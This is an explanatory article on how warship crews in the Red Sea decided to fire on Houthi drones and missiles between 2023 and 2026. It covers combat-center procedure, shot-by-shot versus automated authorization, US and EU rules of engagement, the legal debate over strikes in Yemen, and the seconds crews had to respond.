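# How Warships Decided to Fire on Houthi Drones and Missiles in the Red Sea, 2023–2025

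## What did warships face in the Red Sea, and how does a crew decide to fire?

From October 2023 the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement that controls much of north-western Yemen, fired drones and missiles over the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. They fired first towards Israel, and soon afterwards at merchant ships and the warships guarding them. US and European destroyers, frigates and cruisers shot down many of these weapons, at times almost daily. Admiral Daryl Caudle, then head of the US Navy's East Coast fleet, told Navy Times (*How one warship thwarting a Houthi attack*, 2024) that the fleet had not faced such a long run of deliberate attacks at sea since the Second World War.

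Each of those shots needed human authorization, meaning a person had to permit the weapon to engage. That person can authorize fire on a single target, or authorize it hours in advance on every target that fits a description. The public knows only part of how crews made these decisions while under repeated attack and sharing the airspace with friendly aircraft. The Navy announces what its ships shot down, and officers have talked to reporters, several anonymously, but the orders a given crew fired under are mostly secret.

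### The campaign

The Houthis tied their attacks to the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's assault on Israel on 7 October 2023. They announced that they would target Israeli ships until Israel stopped fighting there, as well as any military unit protecting those ships. *Securing the Maritime Domain in the Red Sea* (2023), written for the Lieber Institute by Raul Pedrozo, who teaches the law of armed conflict at the US Naval War College, describes the first weeks of the attacks.

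In the first engagement, on 19 October, the crew of the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours, according to Navy Times. The Lieber Institute article gives the number of missiles as three. The weapons were flying north, and US officials later concluded that the Houthis had probably not aimed them at the ship. In November, however, the crew of the destroyer USS Hudner shot down a drone that was heading for their ship. On 3 December, three merchant ships in the southern Red Sea reported missile attacks, and Carney's crew shot down three drones while responding to the calls.

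Several military operations grew out of this, and they are easy to confuse. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet, distinguished them at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank (transcript published as *Preserving the Free Flow of Commerce in the Red Sea and Beyond*, 2024). Operation Prosperity Guardian, which the United States announced in December 2023, was meant to reassure shipping companies and share information about threats. By August 2024 it had more than 20 member nations, and an Italian officer led the task force that ran it. US warships escorted particular merchant ships under a separate American authority, first created for the Strait of Hormuz in 2019. Wikoff insisted that the US strikes on Houthi sites in Yemen, which began in January 2024, had nothing to do with Prosperity Guardian.

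The European Union has run its own defensive mission, Operation Aspides, since February 2024, generally with two warships at a time. By the end of August 2026, it had given close protection to more than 720 merchant ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *French Frigate Downed Drone Threatening CMA CGM Ship in Red Sea*.

The same ship could both launch strikes and come under attack. The destroyer USS Gravely launched Tomahawk land-attack missiles from the Red Sea in January 2024. At the end of that month, its crew used a last-resort gun to destroy a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*).

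There were never enough warships to cover the area. Wikoff compared it to the American coast from Boston to Miami, a little over 1,100 nautical miles in a straight line. Traffic through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, fell from about 2,000 ships a month to about 1,000 and stayed there. The Houthis made more than 100 attempts on merchant ships, sank four and killed at least 18 seafarers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Release a Threatening Reminder of Red Sea Strike Capabilities* (2026). The Houthis claim to have targeted 228 ships.

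The warships did much better. No US Navy ship had been hit as of January 2025, according to *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). The article is the fullest public account of how crews worked and draws on interviews with several retired surface warfare officers. One of them, Bradley Martin, said the warships had fought far more engagements in a year than the US Navy had in the previous fifty. A former destroyer captain among them attributed the lack of hits partly to luck. That record also leaves out cases where crews fired at the wrong target. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 jet.

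### The ceasefire and what came after

The United States bombed Yemen heavily from 15 March to 6 May 2025, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Trump’s Comments on Yemen War Suggest US-Ansar Allah Ceasefire Still in Effect*, on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. President Trump then declared the fight over and said that under the deal the Houthis would stop attacking shipping in the Red Sea. Israel was not a party to it, as Wermenbol notes in *An America-First Approach in Yemen*. The Houthis still sank two merchant ships in July 2025, killing at least four people, and in late September a projectile, probably a Houthi missile, set another ablaze in the Gulf of Aden, according to Castanet's *Vessel ablaze in Gulf of Aden off Yemen*.

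The ceasefire seems to have lasted for US warships. In September 2026, when the Houthis were at war with Saudi Arabia, a senior Houthi official told the Associated Press that they had promised the Americans to leave US ships in the Red Sea alone. Trump described a broader promise not to fight the United States at all. Neither side has published the terms, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says ‘Houthis Won’t Fight US’ As Attacks On Saudi Arabia Mount*.

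American crews came under fire again in 2026, this time in a war with Iran. US Central Command said in September that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had targeted a US warship with ballistic missiles twice in two days, without harming any Americans (The Korea Times, 2026, *Iran retaliates against US allies after its oil tankers destroyed*). According to the Navy, the crew of the destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a deployment in that war (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*).

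It is less clear whether the Houthis have resumed attacking other navies. In August 2026 they claimed to have hit a Saudi landing ship and four escorts with ballistic missiles. Two sources in Yemen's recognized government said the target had been out of service for more than a year and was probably empty (Shafaq News, *Houthis claim missile strike on Saudi military vessels*). On the night of 1 October, the crew of the French frigate Languedoc shot down a drone near a container ship they were escorting. Two weeks later, a French frigate's crew shot down a ballistic missile near the Belgian minehunter Primula. Nothing indicates that Primula was the target, and by 26 October no group had claimed the launch and neither government had blamed anyone (Charpentreau, 2026, *French FREMM frigate shoots down ballistic missile near Belgian minehunter*).

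At the end of November the Houthis, who said they now held the land beside the Bab el-Mandeb, declared the route safe for everyone except Saudi ships. Mereja's *Shipping lines return to Suez* reports that only about 25 ships a day were using the route, a third of the number before the attacks began.

### The three main weapons

In June 2024 Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who had been commanding a carrier strike group in the Red Sea, told Janes, the defense publisher, that the Houthis were sending ballistic missiles, anti-ship cruise missiles, one-way attack drones and, more recently, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. Most of the crews' decisions about whether to fire involved the first three, which come through the air.

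A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. The types common in the region have propellers and fly at about the speed of a light airplane, which is slow enough to give a crew time to decide. But the crew may not be certain what the aircraft is. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that the drones "just act like airplanes", and an airplane may be friendly, hostile or neutral.

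An anti-ship cruise missile has a jet or rocket engine and flies much faster than a drone, often just above the waves. At that height, the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is fairly close.

An anti-ship ballistic missile climbs on a high arc and comes down at several times the speed of sound. Radar can detect it early because it flies so high, but its speed leaves a crew little time to respond. One such missile hit the tanker Marlin Luanda in January 2024 and started a fire that burned for nearly a day. According to Janes, USS Laboon was the first US Navy ship to engage a ballistic missile in combat, so US crews had no earlier combat experience to draw on.

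The active-duty officer found missiles simpler, because anything that leaves Yemen at missile speed is a missile and the crew should shoot it. So the two difficulties of air defense came largely from different weapons, with missiles leaving crews too little time and drones leaving them too little knowledge. But a crew could face both at once, and a procedure that works for one may work badly for the other.

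### Who is in the room

A US warship's crew fights from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens where they run the ship's sensors and weapons. European navies usually call it the operations room. Between 10 and 20 people are on watch there at any time. The US Navy calls them watchstanders. Each has a station, and the tactical action officer is in charge.

Some of them watch the air. Others match up the radio and radar signals the ship picks up, follow vessels on the surface or listen for submarines. Usually one person talks to friendly aircraft. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that a visitor would find the place calm. Everyone wears a headset, typically with a different circuit in each ear.

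The captain may be on the bridge or asleep when a threat appears, so the US Navy lets captains authorize the tactical action officer to release weapons. Each captain decides how much authority to delegate. One might let the officer fire at once on an incoming missile but want a call about anything slow and unidentified, while another might let the officer decide in both cases. The captain remains responsible for the shot either way. US rules also allow personnel at any level to judge that an attack is imminent, which matters when there is no time to call the captain.

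The air defense commander for a carrier strike group often works from a cruiser, so the people in its combat information center have to identify aircraft, drones and missiles for several other ships as well as their own.

### One drone, step by step

Suppose a US destroyer is escorting two merchant ships north through the Red Sea at night. A carrier is operating some way off, with jets coming and going. The destroyer's radar detects a small object 35 nautical miles away, flying towards the ships at 2,000 feet and 110 knots. The contact is invented, and so is the exact division of labor among the crew, since positions and titles differ between ships. The difficulties are based on officers' accounts.

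**Detect.** An air warfare watchstander has to decide whether a radar return is a real object. Sand, heat and humidity produce false returns, and crews in the Red Sea regularly saw long streaks that looked like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanished. Aegis, the US combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, filters out some of this clutter if the crew has tuned it to local conditions. Watchstanders remove more by hand. The former destroyer captain worried that people who discard clutter all day might one day discard a missile.

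**Form a track.** This return persists, so Aegis turns it into a track, the system's record of one detected object, with a number, position, course and speed. From here on, the crew relies on the track, which usually matches the object. But when two objects pass close to each other on the radar, the system or a watchstander can swap their tracks, so that the label for one ends up on the other. The former captain gave the example of a drone at the same bearing and range as a friendly jet, but lower.

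**Identify.** The tactical action officer, or a watchstander on the officer's behalf, selects the track on the screen and starts working out what it is, a routine that officers call "hook and look". At 110 knots it could be a drone or a helicopter. One watchstander queries it with IFF (identification friend or foe), which asks an aircraft's transponder to reply. Another checks whether it is emitting signals. The watchstander who talks to aircraft asks whether any of them is in the area, and somebody radios the contact to warn it off. If it comes close enough, a sailor at the ship's optical sight may be able to see it. The contact doesn't answer on any channel, which is evidence for a drone, though a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and a broken radio would also be silent.

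Meanwhile, the other ships are looking at the same object. Crews share tracks and identities over Link 16, a data network that also connects aircraft, and they have to agree on what each track is. If they disagree, someone can force an identity through the network over another crew's objection. The former captain said that this identity had to be right, and that crews were settling many of them at once in very little time.

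Once a crew has identified an object, it must decide whether it may shoot. US rules require either a hostile act or hostile intent, which means the threat of imminent use of force. In the Lieber Institute article, Pedrozo argues that US captains judged the drones of late 2023 correctly. He cites factors a tactical action officer would weigh: the Houthis had threatened US forces and were already attacking merchant ships, the drones were of a type built to crash into targets, and they ignored warnings after closing within 10 nautical miles. He contrasts this with an Iranian drone that flew within 1,500 yards of the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower in the Persian Gulf. It also ignored several warnings, but the Americans did not fire.

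**Choose a weapon.** The officer could use a surface-to-air missile, the ship's gun or electronic jamming against the hypothetical drone, or ask for a fighter from the carrier. The analyst Bryan Clark told Navy Times that crews used nearly everything they had against incoming weapons in the first months, and later relied more on guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors. The choice affects the decision to fire because a gun has a shorter range than a missile. Waiting until the drone is within gun range gives the crew more time to identify it, but less time to try again if they miss.

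**Authorize.** The captain says yes, or the tactical action officer does so on the captain's authority.

**Fire.** A watchstander at a weapons console carries out the order. If the weapon is a missile, the ship's systems then launch it and guide it towards the track.

**Assess.** The watchstanders check whether the drone's track breaks up or disappears. If the drone keeps coming, they go back to choosing a weapon, with the drone now several miles closer. If the track is gone, someone has to confirm that they hit the drone and that the fragments on the radar are not a second one.

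This process may well be orderly with one slow drone, but it is harder with many contacts because the crew runs it for all of them at once, each at a different stage. The former captain said that checking and rechecking identities is hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with fifteen, and harder still when there are missiles and drones among the fifteen. Navy Times reports that a combat information center sometimes has only seconds to complete the whole process.

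### Three forms of authorization

In the example, an officer looked at one track and approved one shot. This is shot-by-shot approval, in which the ship fires only if someone approves that shot. Most people have this in mind when they hear that a human decides.

Supervised automatic fire reverses that default. Once someone switches on a weapon that can find and engage targets by itself, it fires on the targets it finds unless a supervisor stops it in time. Phalanx, the radar-guided 20 mm gun that Gravely's crew used, can work this way against close threats.

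A crew can also approve a class of targets in advance. Aegis lets them load doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that set how the system treats any track that meets certain criteria. A rule might cover everything that comes from the direction of the Yemeni coast above a certain speed and below a certain height. Whoever approves the rule has more than a few seconds to think, but is approving a description without having seen the object. If the description also fits a friendly jet, that person made the mistake when approving the rule, before the jet took off.

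The second and third forms often go together, since a crew can approve a class of targets and then supervise how the system handles them. Delegation from the captain to the tactical action officer changes who decides, but either officer could decide in any of the three ways.

Approving fire in advance would work poorly for the hypothetical drone, because a rule loose enough to cover it would also cover helicopters. It would work much better for a ballistic missile, because hardly anything else moves like one. Crews would therefore probably automate more of their defense against missiles and keep approving shots at drones one by one, at least until there were too many to handle that way.

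Even then, shot-by-shot approval offers limited protection, because the approving officer is looking at a symbol that other watchstanders, or another ship's crew, have identified. If the tracks of a drone and a jet have swapped, the officer can approve a shot at the drone, with good reasons and time to spare, and the missile will go to the jet.

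## What were the ships permitted to shoot at?

A US captain in the Red Sea could shoot at a weapon that threatened the ship without asking a higher headquarters. That permission comes from the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 for US forces operating outside US territory. In a December 2023 article for the Lieber Institute, Pedrozo assessed the first Red Sea shots under these rules.

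The instruction as a whole is secret, but its central section is not. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy in response to a freedom-of-information request. The definitions and general principles are readable, but the department removed most of the examples of behavior that might show hostile intent at sea or in the air. It also cut off one sentence about missile-capable aircraft just before the part a crew would need.

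Regional commanders can also add rules for their own area, and they post these on classified sites. So the public can read the general rules that applied to the crew of the destroyer USS Carney, but not any that US Central Command added for the Red Sea.

### Self-defense without asking

The captain of a US warship has a right and an obligation to defend the ship and other US forces nearby when someone commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. Under the rules, this is unit self-defense. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the government has designated for protection. It also includes force that obstructs a US mission. Hostile intent is a threat to use such force imminently.

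An engagement on 31 December 2023 involved a clear hostile act. *Red Sea Task Force*, a white paper by Chapman and Fox from a student-led project at Case Western Reserve University's law school, describes how US Navy helicopters answered a distress call from the container ship Maersk Hangzhou, which Houthi fighters in four small boats were trying to board. The fighters fired on the helicopters, and the aircrews fired back, sinking three boats and killing at least ten men.

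Launching a missile or a one-way attack drone at a US warship is also a hostile act, according to Pedrozo. If a crew had tracked a missile from the Yemeni coast towards their ship, they could treat the attack as under way. But a crew that first noticed a drone in mid-flight would usually have to judge intent.

Under the rules, the people on the spot must judge whether a threat is imminent from all the facts known to them at the time. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a captain need not wait for a drone to start its dive before firing. The rules call for a warning first when there is time to give one.

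A crew could shoot down a drone while knowing little about its purpose. When the crew of USS Hudner shot one down on 15 November 2023, U.S. Central Command (2023) said that it had come from Yemen and was heading in the ship's direction. The Pentagon then said that the drone had not been targeting the ship (Navy Times, *Navy warship wasn't targeted by drone it shot down, Pentagon says*, 2023).

Two weeks later Carney's crew shot down a drone while escorting a Navy supply ship and a US-flagged merchant ship carrying military equipment. EurAsian Times quotes a Central Command statement that the drone was heading toward the destroyer "although its intentions are unknown". The Pentagon still classed the shot as unit self-defense because the captain believed the drone was a threat.

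Under the rules, a shot can be lawful even if investigators later find that the drone was going somewhere else, because the crew judge hostile intent from what they can see and what they know of the situation. The Navy's count of weapons shot down in self-defense may therefore include some that were never going to hit anything American.

Necessity and proportionality, the two classic limits on self-defense, constrain a crew less here than their names suggest. Under the US definition, force is necessary from the moment there is a hostile act or hostile intent until the threat ends. Proportionality allows a captain to use more force than the attacker did, but no more than a decisive response requires. That limit matters against a boat or a crewed aircraft, whose crew might give up and leave, but the only decisive response to a missile in flight is to destroy or divert it.

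Ships may not fire on something just because it is close. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the US Navy warned pilots in the Persian Gulf region that it might treat aircraft as threats if they approached its ships without answering. Pedrozo stresses that such a zone is not a free-fire zone. If an unknown aircraft enters it and keeps closing in silence, the crew has evidence of hostile intent but must still decide whether that evidence is good enough to justify firing.

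### Weapons aimed at someone else

Unit self-defense is harder to invoke when a weapon is flying towards someone else, as the missiles and drones that Carney's crew shot down on 19 October 2023 probably were. Brigadier General Pat Ryder, the Pentagon press secretary, said that day that he could not be certain of their targets, but they were heading north, "potentially towards targets in Israel". He linked the action to protecting "our partners and our interests" (Department of Defense, *Pentagon Press Secretary Air Force Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder*, 2023).

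Ryder declined to say who gave the order to fire. He pointed instead to the inherent right of US forces to defend themselves (Overt Defense, *USS Carney Shoots Down Houthi Missiles, Drones In Red Sea*, 2023).

Under the standing rules, the reason for firing determined who could authorize it. The captain could fire without asking if he or she thought the weapons might threaten Carney or other US forces. Firing to protect Israel was collective self-defense, meaning the defense of foreign forces, people or property, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorize.

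Pedrozo wrote that the action was "purportedly" collective self-defense. Either leader could have given the authorization in advance, so the crew may have had it before the first launch. Neither Ryder's briefing nor Pedrozo's article shows whether the crew did.

Merchant ships raise the same problem, since most of those under attack flew foreign flags. The country where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for protecting it at sea. According to Pedrozo, US forces may defend a foreign ship if that country asks them to, or if lives are at risk and there is no time to ask. They also need authorization from the President or the Secretary of Defense.

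In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Iranian Spy Ships* (2025), Pedrozo, a specialist who teaches at the Naval War College, wrote that the Secretary of Defense had "apparently" given this authorization for foreign merchant ships. He was inferring that the authorization existed, and he gave no date or terms.

In the early official accounts, crews often had a simpler justification, unit self-defense. On 3 December 2023, Carney's crew were answering distress calls from foreign merchant ships, but Pedrozo describes all three drones they shot down as heading for the destroyer. The helicopter crews who went to help the Singapore-flagged Maersk Hangzhou fired after the Houthis fired at them. A warship close enough to protect a merchant ship is often in danger too, so unit self-defense probably covered many of the shots that protected merchant crews.

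When a US captain is suppressing piracy, the right of unit self-defense also covers the ship under attack, so the captain can defend it without separate authorization from Washington. Pedrozo considers the Houthis' helicopter-borne seizure of the car carrier Galaxy Leader in November 2023 an act of piracy.

His Naval War College colleague Kraska (2024), in *Attacks on U.S. Warships Justify Self-Defense Against Houthi Forces Ashore*, says it is a mistake to treat the Houthis like Somali pirates. He argues that they have ballistic missiles and are organized like a conventional military, so the fighting was armed conflict at sea, not law enforcement. The piracy rule would in any case fit a boarding much better than a missile fired from land.

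Operation Prosperity Guardian did not replace these rules with a common set. It began under the Combined Maritime Forces, an existing naval partnership based in Bahrain, and its legal justification was self-defense. Under the standing rules, US forces working alongside a coalition are to seek common rules, but keep their own if the partners cannot agree. They retain the right to defend themselves even under foreign command.

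UN Security Council Resolution 2722 gave the defenders some support in January 2024. It demanded that the Houthis stop their attacks and took note of the right of states to defend "their vessels". As Chapman and Fox point out, it did not authorize the use of force, which the council can do under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The phrase "their vessels" also leaves open how far a navy may go to defend another country's ship.

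The Houthis rejected the American case. Mohammad Ali al-Houthi, a senior leader, wrote in December 2023 that the Americans had no right to the Red Sea and could not reserve a right to respond there. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, replied in *Houthis Lied* that warships may sail in international waters and may defend others against unlawful violence. The American position is fairly strong on shooting down weapons over those waters, because nobody is on board the weapon and the ship's crew are not using force on another country's territory.

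### Striking a launcher before it fires

A strike on land lacks both of these advantages, though US officials also called it self-defense. Until the end of 2023, US forces answered this series of attacks only at sea. In 2016, they had destroyed Houthi radars on land after attacks on warships. On 2 January 2024, Kraska argued for striking on land again, saying that diplomacy had failed and that the December attacks on the destroyers USS Mason and Carney justified destroying the Houthis' missile and drone sites.

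The first US and British strikes came nine days later. Both governments wrote to the Security Council under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs. The American letter described the strikes as a response to a series of attacks on warships and commercial shipping.

Within days, US forces were also hitting individual missiles on the ground. On 19 January the White House announced strikes on three anti-ship missiles that were aimed at the southern Red Sea and ready to launch. At the end of February, Central Command reported two "self-defense strikes" on six mobile cruise missiles, again because the missiles were ready to launch.

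US officials thus applied the idea of an imminent attack to a weapon that had not yet left the ground. The rules can allow this, because "imminent" does not have to mean "immediate." But a commander who orders a strike ashore has to know what the people beside a launcher are about to do, whereas a destroyer's crew can see an incoming missile on radar.

Other strikes did not require an imminent launch. Daniel Shapiro, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told senators in early 2024 that US forces had hit more than 230 targets through "both deliberate and self-defense strikes". The Department of Defense's *DOD Takes Steps to Restore Stability in Red Sea Area* lists underground weapons stores, radars and a helicopter among the most recent targets.

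Kraska cites a legal argument under which a weapons store can be a lawful target even if nobody is about to fire anything from it. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2016 that once a state has lawfully used force against an armed group, it need not show that another attack is imminent before each further action, provided the hostilities have not ended.

In March 2025, shortly after the US stepped up its bombing, President Trump promised to meet any further Houthi attack with "great force" and said he would hold Iran responsible for every shot. Mike Waltz, his national security adviser, named Iranian trainers and intelligence ships as possible targets. So between 2023 and 2025, US policy moved from stopping weapons in flight, to striking launchers and weapons stores in Yemen, to threatening the Houthis' foreign backers.

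The range of targets clearly widened, but it is less clear whether the authority to approve strikes also moved down the chain of command. None of these statements shows whether a commander in the region could order a strike on a missile about to launch or had to ask Washington first.

The legal objections are stronger here. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only a sufficiently grave use of force gives a state the right to respond in self-defense. The United States rejects this threshold. Kraska argues that the Houthis' drone swarms and missile barrages cross it anyway, and notes that in a later case, over Iranian oil platforms, the court accepted that mining a single warship might be enough. But the court did not accept the American claim of self-defense in that case.

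To justify strikes inside Yemen, Pedrozo relies on the argument that a state may strike an armed group in another country if that country's government is unwilling or unable to stop it. The argument fits the facts, since Yemen's recognized government did not control the launch sites. But he concedes that not all international lawyers accept the principle.

Chapman and Fox object that the United States arguably blurred self-defense with a broader interest in freedom of navigation, but they still conclude that the American and British response was probably proportionate. Part of their reasoning is weak because it cites damage to American warships, and no US Navy ship had been hit by January 2025. Their study ends that month, before the heavier bombing, so its finding cannot be applied to the 2025 campaign.

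Colonel Gary Corn makes an older criticism of the standing rules themselves in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* He calls their self-defense provisions "incorrectly built" and treats service members as agents of the state, not independent actors. The distinction is useful in the Red Sea, where the language of a person's right to self-defense covered everything from a captain protecting a ship to a government bombing a depot, though the captain's claim is much easier to justify.

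### What "defensive" permits in Operation Aspides

The European Union published a clearer mandate for its own mission, Operation Aspides. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on a European Union maritime security operation* (2024), the mission's ships accompany merchant vessels, monitor activity at sea and protect vessels against attack. The operation is to remain "defensive in nature", but its ships may act in self-defense against an imminent or ongoing attack on their own vessels or those of third parties. The mandate therefore openly allows them to defend a foreign merchant ship, which American ships can do only under an authorization whose terms remain unclear.

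The Aspides mandate offers no evident basis for striking a launcher in Yemen. The area of operation consists of straits and international waters, and the task is to protect vessels against attacks at sea. The protection task applies only in part of that area, and the Council left the boundaries to planning documents. If a frigate's crew knew that a missile was about to leave the coast, they could prepare to shoot it down and warn nearby ships, but they would have no apparent authority to destroy it on the ground.

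A Greek officer, Commodore Vasilios Griparis, took command of the operation from a headquarters in Larissa, Greece. He was still in charge, by then a rear admiral, when the European Commission (2026) announced another extension. A separate force commander serves under him. The EU's Political and Security Committee, made up of member states' representatives, has political control of the operation. It can amend the rules of engagement, so those rules could change while the published mandate stayed the same.

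The later decisions mostly added information-gathering, and none of the additions widened the task of protecting ships. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/583* (2025) extended the mission to February 2026 and assigned it to collect information on arms trafficking and on shadow fleets, the tankers that help states evade sanctions. The Council later extended the mission to February 2027. In March 2026 ministers added maritime training for Djibouti and reporting on suspicious activity around undersea infrastructure, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council changes mandates for EUNAVFOR ASPIDES and EUNAVFOR ATALANTA*.

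The rules of engagement are in the operation plan, which the EU has not published with the decision. The decision also lists no national restrictions. Governments that lend ships to a multinational mission often impose their own restrictions, so two captains in Aspides may not have had the same freedom to fire.

### What the crew still had to decide

For most of the weapons that came at a warship, the legal question was settled before the watch began. The captain could shoot down a Houthi missile or attack drone heading for the ship. The crew had to establish what a track was and where it was going, without debating whether the United States was at war with the Houthis or whether the strikes ashore were lawful.

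Under the air operations section of the US rules, a commander is to consider, before using force in self-defense, whether the object is hard to identify by sight or electronically, and whether it is an uncrewed aircraft at all. The commander is also to consider whether civilian aircraft may be nearby, and whether a silent aircraft might be in distress, lost, hijacked, or flown by a pilot trying to defect.

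The readable parts of the rules set no minimum level of certainty for firing. They require a captain to consider everything known at the time and to defend the ship. A captain therefore risks failing in that duty by waiting for better evidence, but risks killing a pilot by firing early. Two competent officers could lawfully make different decisions about the same track.

The self-defense rules also protect crews who make honest mistakes, because compliance depends on what people knew at the time. If the watchstanders tell their captain that a friendly jet is an incoming missile, and the captain has no reason to doubt them, the order to fire could still comply with the rules.

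## How much time did crews have, and how many targets came at once?

When USS Carney came home to Florida in May 2024, its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters how quickly the crew had to respond to an anti-ship ballistic missile: "from start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." He almost certainly meant the time the crew had to decide, not the time from a launch in Yemen to an impact on the ship.

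Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, quotes Robertson at the greatest length. Just before giving the figure, Robertson listed three checks: whether the missile is inbound, whether it is in the envelope (the area the ship's weapons can reach), and whether anyone is on deck, where a launch could hurt them. All three come before the ship fires, so "finish" probably means the launch of the ship's own missile, not the moment it hits.

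Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, had distinguished two intervals three months earlier on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, he said that he could see a ballistic missile "one to two minutes out", and that this gave him 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do. When the interviewer asked Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy head of US Central Command, how long a missile takes to get from launch to ship, he answered with the captain's decision time, also 9 to 15 seconds, so a viewer could easily have confused the two intervals.

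Cooper's other numbers support this reading. He put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 50 miles a minute, so a missile "one to two minutes out" is 50 to 100 miles away. In nine seconds it covers 7.5 miles, and in 20 seconds about 17. The program gave the maximum range of some Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles as about 300 miles, or six minutes of flight at that speed. These figures are rough because a real missile does not hold a constant speed or fly in a straight line, but the flight would still last far longer than nine seconds.

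It is less clear when the interval begins. Nieberg writes that Carney's crew had to detect the missile and decide how to engage it within those seconds, which would put the start at the first radar contact. Smith was describing only the captain's part. But if a captain took 9 to 15 seconds of a process lasting 9 to 20, the watchstanders would have had almost no time for their own work. The officers were probably giving loose estimates of the same interval, and none claimed to be quoting a measurement.

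Whatever the target, the crew has to check for people on deck before firing. In the U.S. Navy's account of Carney's first fight, radar technician Justin Parker was in his sleeping quarters when he heard an order to "clear the weatherdecks", which he had never heard before. Immediately afterwards he heard the ship firing missiles.

Crews cannot investigate much in nine seconds. Robertson said that his crew relied on "pre-planned responses" and that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, the watch teams and the ship's systems, according to Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. The crew had apparently done most of the thinking before the missile appeared, and used the remaining seconds to check that the situation was the one they had planned for.

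### From the horizon to the ship

A crew has to wait for a low-flying cruise missile to clear the horizon, and a standard formula gives the distance at which it comes into view:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in meters

The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which normally bends radar waves slightly downward. The figures that follow illustrate hypothetical engagements.

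If a ship's radar antenna is 15 meters above the water and a missile is flying at 5 meters, the missile comes into view at 4.12 × (√15 + √5), or about 25 km. At 280 meters a second, a little under the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in about 90 seconds. A drone at the same height, flying at 50 meters a second, takes about 8 minutes.

A crew has much more time when a target flies higher, because it comes into view farther away. A cruise missile flying at 50 meters comes into view at about 45 km, which gives the crew 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Drones often fly higher than that. The hypothetical drone in the opening section, flying at 110 knots from 35 nautical miles away, would need 19 minutes to arrive.

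Crews can have less time when they escort merchant ships. Suppose the missile is heading for a merchant ship 10 km from the destroyer, on the side the missile is coming from. The destroyer's radar still picks up the missile at 25 km, but the missile has only 15 km left to fly and hits in 54 seconds.

The ship's own missile also takes time to reach the target. If it averages 900 meters a second and the crew fires 20 seconds after the cruise missile appears, the two meet about 15 km from the ship. If the shot misses and the crew takes ten seconds to realize it, the cruise missile is still 12 km and more than 40 seconds away, so they can fire again. If the crew instead spends another 50 seconds checking the target and first fires at 70 seconds, the two meet about 4 km out. By the time the crew knows that this shot has missed, the cruise missile is 1.5 km away and will hit in five seconds. That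 is too late for a second missile, so they have to rely on the sort of last-resort gun that saved USS Gravely in January 2024.

These calculations assume that the crew has only its own radar. An aircraft overhead can see much farther and pass a target's track to the ship over Link 16. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, the carrier group commander, told *60 Minutes* that early in the deployment his group would detect a Houthi surveillance drone, and a ballistic or cruise missile attack would follow five or ten minutes later. The group concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim. A crew that knew the pattern could treat the drone as a warning.

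Robertson also mentioned days when the Houthis launched something and nothing reached the Red Sea. He must have been hearing about launches that never came near his ship, though he did not say from whom. Some crews therefore had minutes of general warning before they had seconds to decide about a particular missile. How often they got that warning is not public.

### Checking identities while the clock runs

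A rough calculation shows why the former destroyer captain who spoke to Ziezulewicz found fifteen aircraft so much harder to check than two. If one "hook and look" takes 15 seconds, checking two aircraft takes half a minute. Checking fifteen takes 3 minutes and 45 seconds, which is longer than the sea-skimming missile takes to hit the ship.

Real crews do better than this, because several people work in parallel and start with the tracks that look most dangerous. But crews also have to repeat the checks. The captain said a drone and a jet can swap tracks on the screen, so the Navy trains watchstanders to "hook and look and verify and interrogate again". A second round of checks on all fifteen aircraft brings the total to seven and a half minutes, nearly as long as the low-flying drone takes to arrive.

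Experienced officers save time by recognizing patterns. If the captain had seen an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the carrier, he would first have thought it was an F/A-18 and expected other systems to confirm that soon. That guess is sensible, but it relies on height, speed and direction, none of which is unique to friendly aircraft. A fighter can also fly at about 540 knots, the speed of the cruise missile in the example. Crews can also mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, as the crew of USS Gettysburg did when they shot down a friendly jet.

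Crews have more time to assess a drone than a missile, but the extra time may not help. Their queries may still be unanswered after eight minutes, just as they were after one. Any new evidence has to come from a change in the drone's behavior, such as its course, or from someone seeing it.

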